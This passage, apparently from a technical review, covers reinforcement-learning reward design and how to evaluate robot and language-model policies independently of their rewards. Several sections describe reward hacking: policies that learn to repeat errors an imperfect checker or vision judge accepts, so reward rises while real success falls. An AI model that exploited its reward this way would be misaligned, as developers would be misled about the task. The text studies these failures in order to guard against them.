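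The checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict these results. Accuracy could collapse even when the checker initially accepted very few wrong answers. In another comparison, accepting near misses unevenly around the correct answer caused a collapse, while accepting them evenly only made learning stall, despite a strictly higher error rate.

A hypothetical example shows how this fits with the result about random errors. A judge accepts 80% of successes, 5% of ordinary failures and 95% of a rare kind that initially makes up a tenth of all failures. Overall, it accepts 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 95% = 14% of failures, so J is 0.66 and success rises at first. But the judge rewards the rare failure more often than success, so that failure grows faster. Once it makes up five sixths of all failures, the judge accepts 80% of failures, J is zero, and success begins to fall. Luo and colleagues'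 drawer runs, in which success and wrong-object failures rose together, resemble the early part of this process.

The third step of the argument therefore holds for errors that a policy can learn to repeat. Random errors slow learning, but a developer can often make up for them with more training.

### How much a rising reward shows

A worse policy can even receive a higher reward. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) re-examined reports that a language model learns mathematics almost as well from wrong answers as from right ones. They found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers in the training data were correct. With those removed, a Qwen model trained on wrong answers scored 8% to 10% lower on test problems than one trained on correct answers, and about the same as one rewarded only for putting its final answer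 in a box.

The model's average reward, however, was 149% higher on the wrong answers. These were mistakes the same Qwen model had made before, so it could easily reproduce them. Anyone who chose between the two training sets by comparing reward curves would have chosen the worse one.

Under Rad and colleagues' formula, accuracy should have fallen in this experiment, because a correct answer never matched a wrong label. The trained model still solved more problems than the untrained one when each had a single attempt per problem, perhaps because it had learned to present its answers properly. It solved fewer when each had several attempts. Even an external measure can therefore be misleading here if it allows only one attempt.

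A rising reward is still evidence of progress, but the more often reward rises without progress, the weaker that evidence is. Suppose 80% of similar training runs improve the policy, and the reward rises in 95% of those runs and in 60% of the others. After seeing the reward rise, an experimenter should put the chance of real improvement at 0.76 / (0.76 + 0.12) = 86%, up from 80%. If the reward stays flat, the chance falls to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.08) = 33%. Under these assumptions, the experimenter learns much more from a flat reward than from a rising one.

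### Why not train on the external measure?

External measures have gaps too. Luo and colleagues counted a wrong-object failure only if the robot also failed to open the requested drawer, so they missed rollouts in which it opened both. Even in the runs trained on true completion, the share of all rollouts in which the robot opened the wrong drawer further rose by 5.0 points, while wrong-object failures rose by only 1.6. With Robometer as the reward, the wider count rose by 15.7 points. The narrower count was enough to identify the right cause, but it understated how often the robot disturbed the other drawer.

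A measure that is good enough to judge a policy should often be used to train it too. True completion was the better reward in the drawer task, and in a board game the agent can be trained on the result itself.

Cost is the usual obstacle. Egashira and colleagues note that the true checker is often too expensive or technically infeasible to use in training. A person may be able to label a few hundred rollouts for an evaluation but not the thousands that each new training run needs.

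Training on an imperfect measure also reduces its value as evidence. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones, and half of a model's answers are correct. An accepted answer is then correct 91% of the time. If the model trains on this checker and learns to make only the kind of mistake it accepts, an accepted answer is no more likely to be correct than any other. Egashira and colleagues observed almost exactly this with the checker that accepted near misses, which was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about step 50. The same checker could still have been useful for judging a model trained on something else.

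A developer with the resources to train on the external measure should therefore do so and keep a different measure for evaluation. The second measure will have faults too, but the developer doesn't need to search endlessly for a better one. It can be no more accurate than the first, as long as its errors are different, because the policy has had no incentive to learn to exploit them. If training has produced a policy whose failures pass the first measure 90% of the time, a second measure that wrongly accepts 10% of those failures will still catch most of them. It may catch almost none if both measures rely on the same camera view.

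### A reward that teaches without measuring

A more fundamental objection is that a reward doesn't need to measure performance to be useful. Singh and colleagues ask which reward a designer should choose when the sole aim is to get the best behaviour from a particular agent. Research on faulty rewards, by contrast, usually treats any gap between reward and performance as a defect. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), for instance, the designer has a true reward function, and the agent receives a proxy that approximates it because the designer's preferences are hard to specify.

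Their framework uses two functions. A fitness function F judges the agent's whole life, which the designer records as a history h of observations and actions. A reward function r guides the agent's learning during that life. The optimal reward is

r\* = argmax E[F(h)], over all r in a set of candidates,

where h is the history that results when the agent learns from r. The candidates include the fitness-based reward, which simply pays the agent whenever its fitness increases. The optimal reward therefore can't do worse than the fitness-based reward by the designer's own standard. The interesting cases are those in which it does better.

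Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, expect these cases to arise when the agent is limited in some way. In one of their experiments, a simulated bird lives on a grid of nine cells with three dead-end corridors. A worm is at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, another appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. The bird knows its location and whether it is hungry, but it can see a worm only when they are in the same cell.

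The bird learns a model of its world by counting how often each action led from one observation to another, then plans as far ahead as it needs to. The model treats the current observation as a complete description of the world, so the bird can't consider which corridors it has just found empty. The bird also comes to expect food wherever it has eaten before. With a reward of 1 for eating and 0 otherwise, it gets stuck.

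Sorg and colleagues searched for a better reward among weighted sums of two terms and found

r = 0.147 E + 0.989 (1 − 1/c),

where E is 1 if the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and c is the number of steps since it last took the same action in the same situation. Repeating an action immediately earns nothing from the second term, while an action it last took ten steps ago earns 0.89. The third column of the table converts their averages into totals for a run of 200,000 steps.

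| Agent | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded only for eating | 0.0000086 | about 2 |
| Acts at random | 0.0060 | about 1,200 |
| Given the best reward found | 0.0745 | about 14,900 |
| Remembers where it has looked | 0.1153 | about 23,100 |

The bird rewarded for exactly what the designer wanted did far worse than one that moved at random. The best reward made the bird keep visiting the corridors systematically, without ever stopping, which partly made up for its lack of memory. The last agent in the table had that memory and did better still.

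But the better reward is a poor measure of how many worms the bird eats. Eating contributes only 0.147 × 0.0745 = 0.011 to the reward per step, whereas the second term can contribute up to 0.989. A bird that toured the grid without eating could have almost the same learning curve. Sorg and colleagues could identify the best reward only because they counted worms.

The best reward can reverse the designer's preferences. In one experiment in Sorg's thesis, eating a worm is worth 0.04 to the designer and eating a fish is worth 1, but the agent has to carry a worm to the pond to catch a fish. Learning to fish takes about 12,000 steps. For agents that lived between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward encouraged eating worms and penalized eating fish, because they had too little time left to benefit from fishing. For agents that lived longer, the best reward penalized eating worms and encouraged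 eating fish.

Singh and colleagues also describe a case in which reward can rise for a long time with no progress by the designer's measure. Their agent has to open boxes and eat the food inside before it escapes, but in one version the boxes are empty for the first 10,000 of its 20,000 steps. The best reward gives a hungry agent −0.01 while a box is opening and −0.05 otherwise. The agent therefore practises opening boxes while its fitness remains zero, and it is ready when the food appears. An experimenter who checked after 5,000 steps would have seen rising reward and no food eaten, which usually means a policy is exploiting its reward.

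Other reward functions in the same experiment led agents to keep the boxes open even more often, but those agents didn't stop to eat. During the empty period, a helpful reward and a harmful one might both have produced busy agents with rising scores. Singh and colleagues distinguished them by measuring lifetime fitness for 54,000 candidate rewards.

The bird's reward permanently changes what the bird tries to do. The best-known form of reward shaping instead adds hints to a reward without changing which policy is best. These hints speed up learning, but they can't help an agent that will never reach the best policy.

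The advantage should shrink as the agent's limits disappear. In another version of the worm experiment, the bird could see the worm but plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. The designed reward helped at intermediate depths, sometimes as much as two extra steps of planning would have. Once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, enough to reach any worm, no other reward could improve on the simple reward for eating.

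These are tiny simulated worlds in which the designer's goal is exact and testing a reward takes very little computation. Nobody could try 54,000 rewards on a real robot. But later work still separates the two roles of a reward. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes a teacher who replaces the original reward with one that helps the agent learn faster. OBELIX's reward for approaching any nearby object may have worked similarly, since a robot that never approaches anything will never push a box.

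Language models provide similar evidence. Razin and colleagues, who proved that training is slow when a reward model's scores barely differ, trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on several proxy rewards and also directly on the "true" reward, a high-quality reward model that stood in for human preferences. None of the five learned proxies correctly ranked more than 66% of pairs of the model's own initial answers. Yet for the first couple of passes through the data, training on a proxy raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. The proxies' scores varied more, with variances of 0.31 to 0.63 compared with 0.26 for the true reward.

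The gap between reward and performance therefore doesn't always need fixing. Replacing the bird's reward with an accurate count of worms would have cut its catch from about 14,900 to 2. A developer who finds such a gap needs to know whether the agent does the task better or worse than it would with other rewards, and the reward itself can't show this. The answer can also change during training. When Razin and colleagues trained on a proxy for long enough, the true reward levelled off sooner than when they trained on it directly, and they warn that it may then fall.

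## How to carry out an independent evaluation

An independent evaluation measures task performance in a way that the reward's mistakes can't distort. It has to meet four conditions:

- The measure uses information that the reward lacks.
- Nobody trained the policy on the measure.
- Nobody used the measure to choose the policy from several candidates.
- The experimenter decided what counts as success before running the trials.

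### How an evaluation loses its independence

Suppose one camera and one vision-language model supply a robot's reward during training and then score its evaluation rollouts. If the model mistakes a cube held just above a box for one inside it, it will make the same mistake in the evaluation. A different model might detect the gap between the cube and the box. But if the camera points straight down and its images don't show the gap, only another viewpoint or sensor will help. An experimenter who doesn't know which problem the reward has should evaluate with both a different model and a different viewpoint or sensor.

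The survey *Physical AI* (2026) advises against evaluating the final policy with a learned judge that supplied its training reward. The same advice applies to a judge that only selected which attempts the policy would imitate, as in VLAW, because the policy still learned to produce what that judge accepts.

Vague success criteria let the evaluator's hopes influence the score. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit and colleagues describe how three of them watched a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink, hesitate above the table and tip the cup over while putting it down. Two called this a failure and one a success. The paper recommends that the person who designed the behaviour write a detailed criterion and that someone else apply it, which makes gaps in the wording easier to spot.

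The time limit is part of the success criterion. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute, 2025) reports that robots turned a mug the right way up more often in reality than in simulation. A person decided when to stop the real trials, while the simulator stopped at a fixed time. Applying the simulator's limit to the real recordings lowered the success rate to a level similar to that in simulation. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), a collection of 2,518 rollouts by seven policies, also let the operator decide when to stop, so an operator who waited longer could have raised a policy's score.

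### Why the best policy needs a second test

Choosing a policy by its score makes that score too high, even if the measure itself is perfect. Suppose eight policies each succeed exactly half the time, and each gets 12 trials. Let F(k) be the probability that one policy succeeds at most k times. The probability that all eight do so is F(k)⁸, so the expected number of successes for the best one is

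Σ (1 − F(k)⁸), with k running from 0 to 11.

If eight agents each have a true success rate of 50% and are tested in 12 trials, the best of them will score 8.4 successes on average, or 70%. It looks 20 points better than it is, and an experimenter could easily credit its training method with the difference. More trials reduce the effect but don't remove it, since the best of the eight would still score about 60% on average with 50 trials each, and 55% with 200.

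If the experimenter runs the winner again on fresh trials, its expected score is the correct 50%. In practice some candidates are better than others, so the winner is often a good choice, but its first score still tends to be too high. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* recommends a similar two-stage procedure for algorithms, in which researchers choose the settings and then rerun the experiment with them.

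The same thing happens when a developer saves a policy every hour and reports the best one, or tries several reward models and keeps the one whose policy did best.

### Where an external measure can come from

| Source | Cost | Blind spots | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator state | Very low per rollout, once someone has built the simulator | Differences from the real world, and outcomes for which nobody wrote a rule | Large comparisons and frequent checks during development |
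| Added instrument | Installation and calibration for each task | Everything except the quantity it measures | Outcomes that cameras miss, such as force or insertion depth |
| People watching the robot or a video | A few minutes per rollout | Whatever their view hides, plus fatigue and disagreement | Final evaluations, and checks on the other sources |
| Automatic judge checked against people | Low per rollout, plus a labelled sample | Often depth, contact and hidden objects | Thousands of routine rollouts |

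Simulator state is the best choice when the question is about behaviour in the simulator, as it was for most of the drawer runs. It is a less reliable guide to behaviour in the real world. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) tested a policy called Open π₀ in both settings. The policy put a toy eggplant in a sink in 47 of 50 real trials but only 6 of 50 simulated ones. It put the eggplant in a basket in 7 real trials and 45 simulated ones.

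An added instrument can answer questions that a success rate leaves open. Kress-Gazit and colleagues attached a contact sensor to a robot that pushes a bowl of fruit across a table. They preferred the robot not to touch the table while pushing, so they required that whenever the contact reading c exceeded 100, the height z of the robot's hand exceeded 0.25. A program can check this rule at every moment and compute how comfortably the robot kept it:

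margin = min over time of max(100 − c, z − 0.25).

A negative margin means the robot broke the rule. The sensor reads about 20 when nothing touches it, so a rollout where the robot never reaches the bowl gets a margin of about 80. These rollouts formed a separate group in the results and showed which of six policies missed the bowl most often. A robot that never touches the bowl also never breaks the rule, so the rule alone isn't enough to evaluate a policy.

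People can judge almost any task, but they are slow. Zhou and colleagues report that one evaluation of a general-purpose robot policy took over 100 hours of human work for about 2,500 rollouts, or about 2.4 minutes each. A few hundred rollouts are often enough, as in the check for wrong-object failures described earlier.

### Letting a machine do the scoring

Zhou and colleagues built robot stations that test policies around the clock. A vision-language model decides from an image whether the attempt succeeded, and a second policy then puts the objects back. To prepare the model for a new scene, they label about 1,000 images of success and failure, and they use it only if it classifies over 95% of new images correctly. One station ran about 850 trials in 24 hours and needed human help three times.

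The automatic test's results had an average correlation of 0.942 with those of human-run tests of six policies on five tasks. A second measure covers ranking mistakes. For each policy, it finds the largest difference in human-measured success between that policy and any other that the automatic test ranks in the wrong order, then averages these differences over the policies. The result was 0.015, where 0 is perfect.

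These averages hide one weak task. The table shows how often each policy folded a cloth in 50 trials.

| Policy | Human-run test | Automatic test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 12 | 13 |
| SuSIE | 10 | 9 |
| MiniVLA | 8 | 8 |
| Open π₀ | 3 | 12 |
| Octo | 2 | 4 |
| SuSIE-LL | 0 | 0 |

On this task alone, the correlation is 0.72 and the ranking measure is 0.063. Open π₀ tied with the best policy on the automatic test, although people found that it succeeded only a quarter as often. Over all 30 combinations of policy and task, the two tests gave the same count 18 times, and the automatic count was higher in 10 of the other 12. The errors therefore tend to be false positives, as they do for many reward models. Zhou and colleagues examined 50 trials with the eggplant more closely and found three false positives, which occurred because the reset had failed, presumably leaving the eggplant in the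 sink from the trial before.

A newer system, *ScaleEvals* (Sandhu, Sick and colleagues, 2026), leaves out the resets and lets the robot carry on from wherever the last attempt left the objects. A vision-language model looks at the table, makes up a task and writes yes-or-no questions for scoring it, such as whether the robot grasped the marker. After the attempt, Gemini 3 Flash answers the questions from the video. People spend 5 minutes on every 100 rollouts, compared with 4 hours for ordinary testing.

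On 1,454 of these questions, the model agreed with people 90.7% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would answer all three questions about a task correctly in only about 75% of attempts (0.907³). Most of the remaining errors were again false positives. As with other vision-based judges, they occurred when depth was ambiguous, something blocked the view, or contact was uncertain.

The system's ranking of five policies had a correlation of 0.94 with their average progress in separate human-scored tests, but the success rates differed widely. The best policy succeeded in 13.1% of the made-up tasks and 31.6% of the human-scored ones, and the worst policy succeeded in 0.6% and 12.5%. The tasks were different, so neither set of figures is wrong, but a developer who wants to know how often a robot will complete a particular job has to test it on that job.

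Some evaluations leave out the robot too. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), a learned video model predicts the results of each policy's actions, and GPT-5 judges the videos. Across six policies, the predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.983. But Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of only 0.05 when they used another video model on six policies in *AnyRank*. The judge also makes errors. In *Robot-Factored World Models via Robot Rendering* (2026), GPT-5.4 agreed with the simulator's record on only 81.6% of videos, even though these came directly from the simulator rather than from a predictive model.

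### Correcting an automatic judge with a human sample

An experimenter can correct for an automatic judge's bias without much human labor by having people score a random sample of each policy's rollouts. Suppose the judge passes 62% of a policy's 1,000 rollouts. People score a random 100 of them and find 50 successes, while the judge passed 60 of the same 100. The judge therefore overestimates this policy's success rate by about 10 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 62 − 10 = 52%.

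If the judge wrongly passed 12 of the 100 and wrongly failed 2, the corrected estimate is uncertain by about 7 points either way, compared with 10 points for the human scores alone. The improvement is modest because the judge makes many mistakes.

The sample has to come from the policy under test, since the judge's error rates can change with the policy. *Physical AI* recommends reporting both of the judge's error rates for each type of failure, which would reveal a judge that is accurate on dropped objects but not on wrong ones. *R2S-Eval* (2026) adds that an evaluator's scores should stabilize as trials accumulate.

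### Running the trials

The following procedure works for a robot and, with small changes, for most other learning agents:

1. Write down the success criterion, the time limit and the types of failure to count.
2. Choose a set of starting situations and use every one of them for every policy.
3. Stop training and switch exploration off.
4. Run the policies in random order within the same session.
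5. Hide which policy is running from the operator and from anyone who scores the result.
6. Score every valid trial, and state which trials were invalid and why.
7. Report the counts and an interval for each outcome.

The starting situation can affect success more than the choice of policy does. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested two shirt-folding policies from the same five starting positions of the shirt, which they matched by overlaying camera images. The policies succeeded 72% and 80% of the time. Both always succeeded from three of the positions and mostly failed from another. If one policy had by chance started mostly from the easy positions and the other mostly from the hard ones, the first would have wrongly appeared much better.

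Test conditions also change over time. After someone reorganised the laboratory, one of these policies failed all eight trials from starting positions where it had previously succeeded in 13 of 20. If its success rate had still been 65%, the probability of eight failures in a row would have been 0.35⁸, or about 1 in 4,400. Zhou and colleagues found that their robot's scores changed after about eight hours because its motors overheated. If an experimenter tests one policy in the morning and another in the afternoon, such changes look like differences between the policies. If the experimenter alternates between the policies instead, the changes affect them all about equally.

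Hiding the policy's identity matters most when a person resets the scene or judges a close case. The Toyota team ran 1,800 real trials this way, 50 for each combination of task, policy and condition, and separately checked the quality of the human scoring.

The experimenter should switch exploration off for the evaluation unless the robot will keep learning in use. In that case, the experimenter should leave learning and exploration on and apply the external measure to every rollout.

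### Counting more than success

A single success rate doesn't show how a policy fails. Kress-Gazit and colleagues therefore recommend a rubric, a list of yes-or-no questions that the evaluator answers for every trial. In one of their tasks, a two-armed robot has to pick up two spatulas, flip a pancake, lift it and put it on a plate.

| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked up both spatulas | 18 of 18 | 17 of 17 | 23 of 23 |
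| Flipped the pancake | 18 of 18 | 16 of 17 | 23 of 23 |
| Lifted the pancake | 15 of 18 | 12 of 17 | 5 of 23 |
| Collided with something | 0 of 18 | 2 of 17 | 0 of 23 |
| Succeeded overall | 15 of 18 | 11 of 17 | 4 of 23 |

Policy C succeeded in only 17% of trials, but it picked up the spatulas and flipped the pancake in every one. Almost all of its failures came from a single step, so a developer who saw only the success rate might discard a policy that needs help with one movement.

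Two policies can also succeed about equally often but fail in different ways. In another of their tests, two policies put an energy bar on a tray in 13 and 14 of 20 trials. The first usually failed because it didn't grasp the bar or dropped it. The second picked up the bar every time, but in its six failures it moved away from the tray or put the bar somewhere else.

The rubric should include a question about each failure the reward is likely to miss. If the reward model can't tell two drawers apart, for example, the evaluator should record whether the robot opened the wrong one, even in successful trials, since a robot can open both. Notes in ordinary words are also worth keeping, as the Edinburgh group recommended in the 1990s, because the rubric can't cover failures that nobody anticipated.

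### Intervals and the number of trials

Policy A's 15 successes in 18 trials make a success rate of 83%, but other true rates could easily have produced the same count. A common way to find the range is the Wilson interval. With p̂ the observed rate, n the number of trials and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its ends are

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

For Policy A, with p̂ = 15/18 and n = 18, the interval runs from 61% to 94%. Policy B's runs from 41% to 83% and Policy C's from 7% to 37%. A is clearly better than C, but it's uncertain whether A is better than B. Kress-Gazit and colleagues put the probability that B is better at 0.11. With ten times as many trials and the same percentages, they would have had little doubt that A is better. A report should therefore give the counts as well as the percentages.

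Navasardyan and colleagues note that researchers typically compare robot policies on 20 to 30 real trials. An experimenter needs nearly 400 trials of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 60% success, and about 90 for a difference between 50% and 70%. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) shows that recording partial progress can reduce these numbers, because a score for each attempt contains more information than whether it succeeded.

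An experimenter should either fix the number of trials in advance or use a sequential test, which allows for repeated checks. If they instead run an ordinary 5% test at five equally spaced points and stop once the difference looks significant, they will find a difference between two identical policies about 14% of the time.

All these intervals describe one trained policy. Training again with the same reward produces a different policy, and *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* shows that 30 agents trained by one algorithm on the same maze can vary widely. A claim about a reward or a training method therefore needs several training runs, each with its own trials.

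### Ranking policies across laboratories

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) spreads evaluation over seven universities. An evaluator arranges a scene, makes up a task and runs two policies one after the other from closely matched starting positions, knowing only the network address of each policy. The evaluator then scores each policy's progress from 0 to 100, says which one they preferred and explains why. In 11% of comparisons the preference didn't match the progress scores, often because both policies got equally far but one moved more decisively.

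A statistical model then turns the preferences into a ranking. In the simplest version, the Bradley–Terry model, each policy has a strength θ, and the probability that evaluators prefer policy A to policy B is

1 / (1 + exp(θ_B − θ_A)).

If θ_A is 1 higher than θ_B, evaluators should prefer A 73% of the time. Atreya and colleagues recommend a version that also allows for tasks that are harder in general or for particular policies.

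To test the method, evaluators ran all seven policies on every task, which took 4,284 rollouts. Each policy's average progress across these rollouts determined its place in a reference ranking. The rankings from 612 paired comparisons matched this reference better than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good match. But the reference ranking used the same tasks as the paired comparisons, which gave the paired comparisons an advantage over the fixed-task test.

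Badithela and colleagues later reanalysed RoboArena data with a sequential test that limits the probability of even one wrong ordering to 10%. Seven policies make 21 pairs, and the simplest way to stay within the limit is to allow each pair an error probability of 0.1/21, or about 0.005. Their method needs fewer trials because, once a pair's order is settled, it reallocates that pair's error probability to the undecided pairs. In one comparison of four policies, this halved the number of trials needed.

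After 5,106 rollouts, the sequential test could place two policies at the bottom but couldn't separate the other five. The RoboArena leaderboard's ranking method still produced a complete order from these evaluations. It gave second place to a policy that was fifth in average progress. In the comparison of four policies, it ranked this policy above one that the sequential test, with all the data, found to be better. A developer who picks the top policy from such a leaderboard may get one that is no better than others ranked below it.

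Atreya and colleagues also warn that a ranking can lose its value once developers optimise for it. A team that submits 20 versions of a policy and keeps the highest-ranked one has used the leaderboard to choose the policy, even if every comparison was blind.

### Testing a walking robot like an infant

Psychologists who study how infants learn to walk can't ask the infants what they have learned, so they vary an obstacle in small steps and measure the child's movements. Crowley, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robots Like Human Infants*, applied this approach to a simulated two-legged robot, Cassie. They used slopes, drop-offs, gaps and bridges similar to those in the infant studies, and ran 50 trials at each of 101 difficulty levels for each obstacle.

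The controllers in the comparison had the same reward function but had trained on different terrain. The reward encouraged the robot to follow its commanded speed, keep to a stepping rhythm and use little torque. The tests showed where each controller failed and what it did just before, which a single average reward for each controller would not have shown.

Controllers trained on a single obstacle were the best at that obstacle. Those with more varied training did no better at gaps than a controller that couldn't see the ground, and they succeeded on bridges less than 78% of the time even at the easiest level.

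Infants with several months of walking experience slow down before a steep slope. The robot Cassie barely changed its speed before any obstacle, but it did adjust its feet. As drop-offs got higher, three of the controllers placed their last step closer to the edge, at about 8 cm instead of about 15 cm, which shortens the step down. Crowley and colleagues suggest that the reward may explain the steady speed, since it penalised any departure from the command. The measurements revealed a possible fault in the reward that the reward curve could not have shown.

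Such tests are easy to run on a simulated robot, because the simulator records every foot position and nobody has to repair the robot after a fall. On a real robot, an experimenter could still vary one thing, such as the distance between the right and wrong drawers, and find the point at which the policy starts to fail.

### A plan for checking a robot that scores itself

*Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* (Schaffer, Elkhayat and colleagues, 2026) proposes taking a robot's reward from the policy's own image encoder, the part that turns a camera image into a list of numbers. The paper is a research plan and has no results for the reward yet.

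The robot has already learned from human demonstrations to put a small cube in a container. The final image of each successful demonstration goes through a frozen copy of the encoder, and the resulting lists of numbers serve as references. After a new attempt, the system computes the average squared distance d from the final image to the k nearest references, and the reward is

s = exp(−d/τ),

where τ sets how quickly the reward falls with distance. With τ = 0.1, for example, an image at a distance of 0.02 earns 0.82 and one at 0.2 earns 0.14. The attempt counts as a success if s exceeds a threshold.

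The method needs no separate reward model, but the policy and reward depend on the same encoder and may use the same camera. If the encoder represents a cube in the container and a cube held just above it almost identically, both will be rewarded as successes, and the policy can't easily respond to them differently either.

Schaffer and colleagues therefore plan a separate evaluation. They will define success before collecting data. An attempt will succeed if, within the deadline, the right object rests in the right container for a set time after the robot lets go. People who don't know the training method or the reward will label videos of the attempts, and nobody will train the policy on these labels. The learning curves will show the reward and the verified success rate side by side. A comparison run will use human verdicts as the reward, which should separate problems with the reward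 from problems with the learning algorithm.

This design meets most of the conditions for independence. The main open question is whether the videos come only from the camera that supplies the reward. If they do, the people watching them may miss the same failures that the reward misses, so adding a second viewpoint would make the evaluation much stronger.

The plan sets a target of at most 2% false positives. To show this with 95% confidence, the researchers would need about 150 labelled failures with no false positives, since 0.98¹⁴⁹ = 0.05. Their existing policy, trained only on demonstrations, succeeded in 28 of 50 trials, so the minimum of 100 baseline trials would produce about 44 failures. Even with no false positives among those, the researchers could only show that the rate is below about 7%. They would also have to measure the rate again on the new policy's failures after training.
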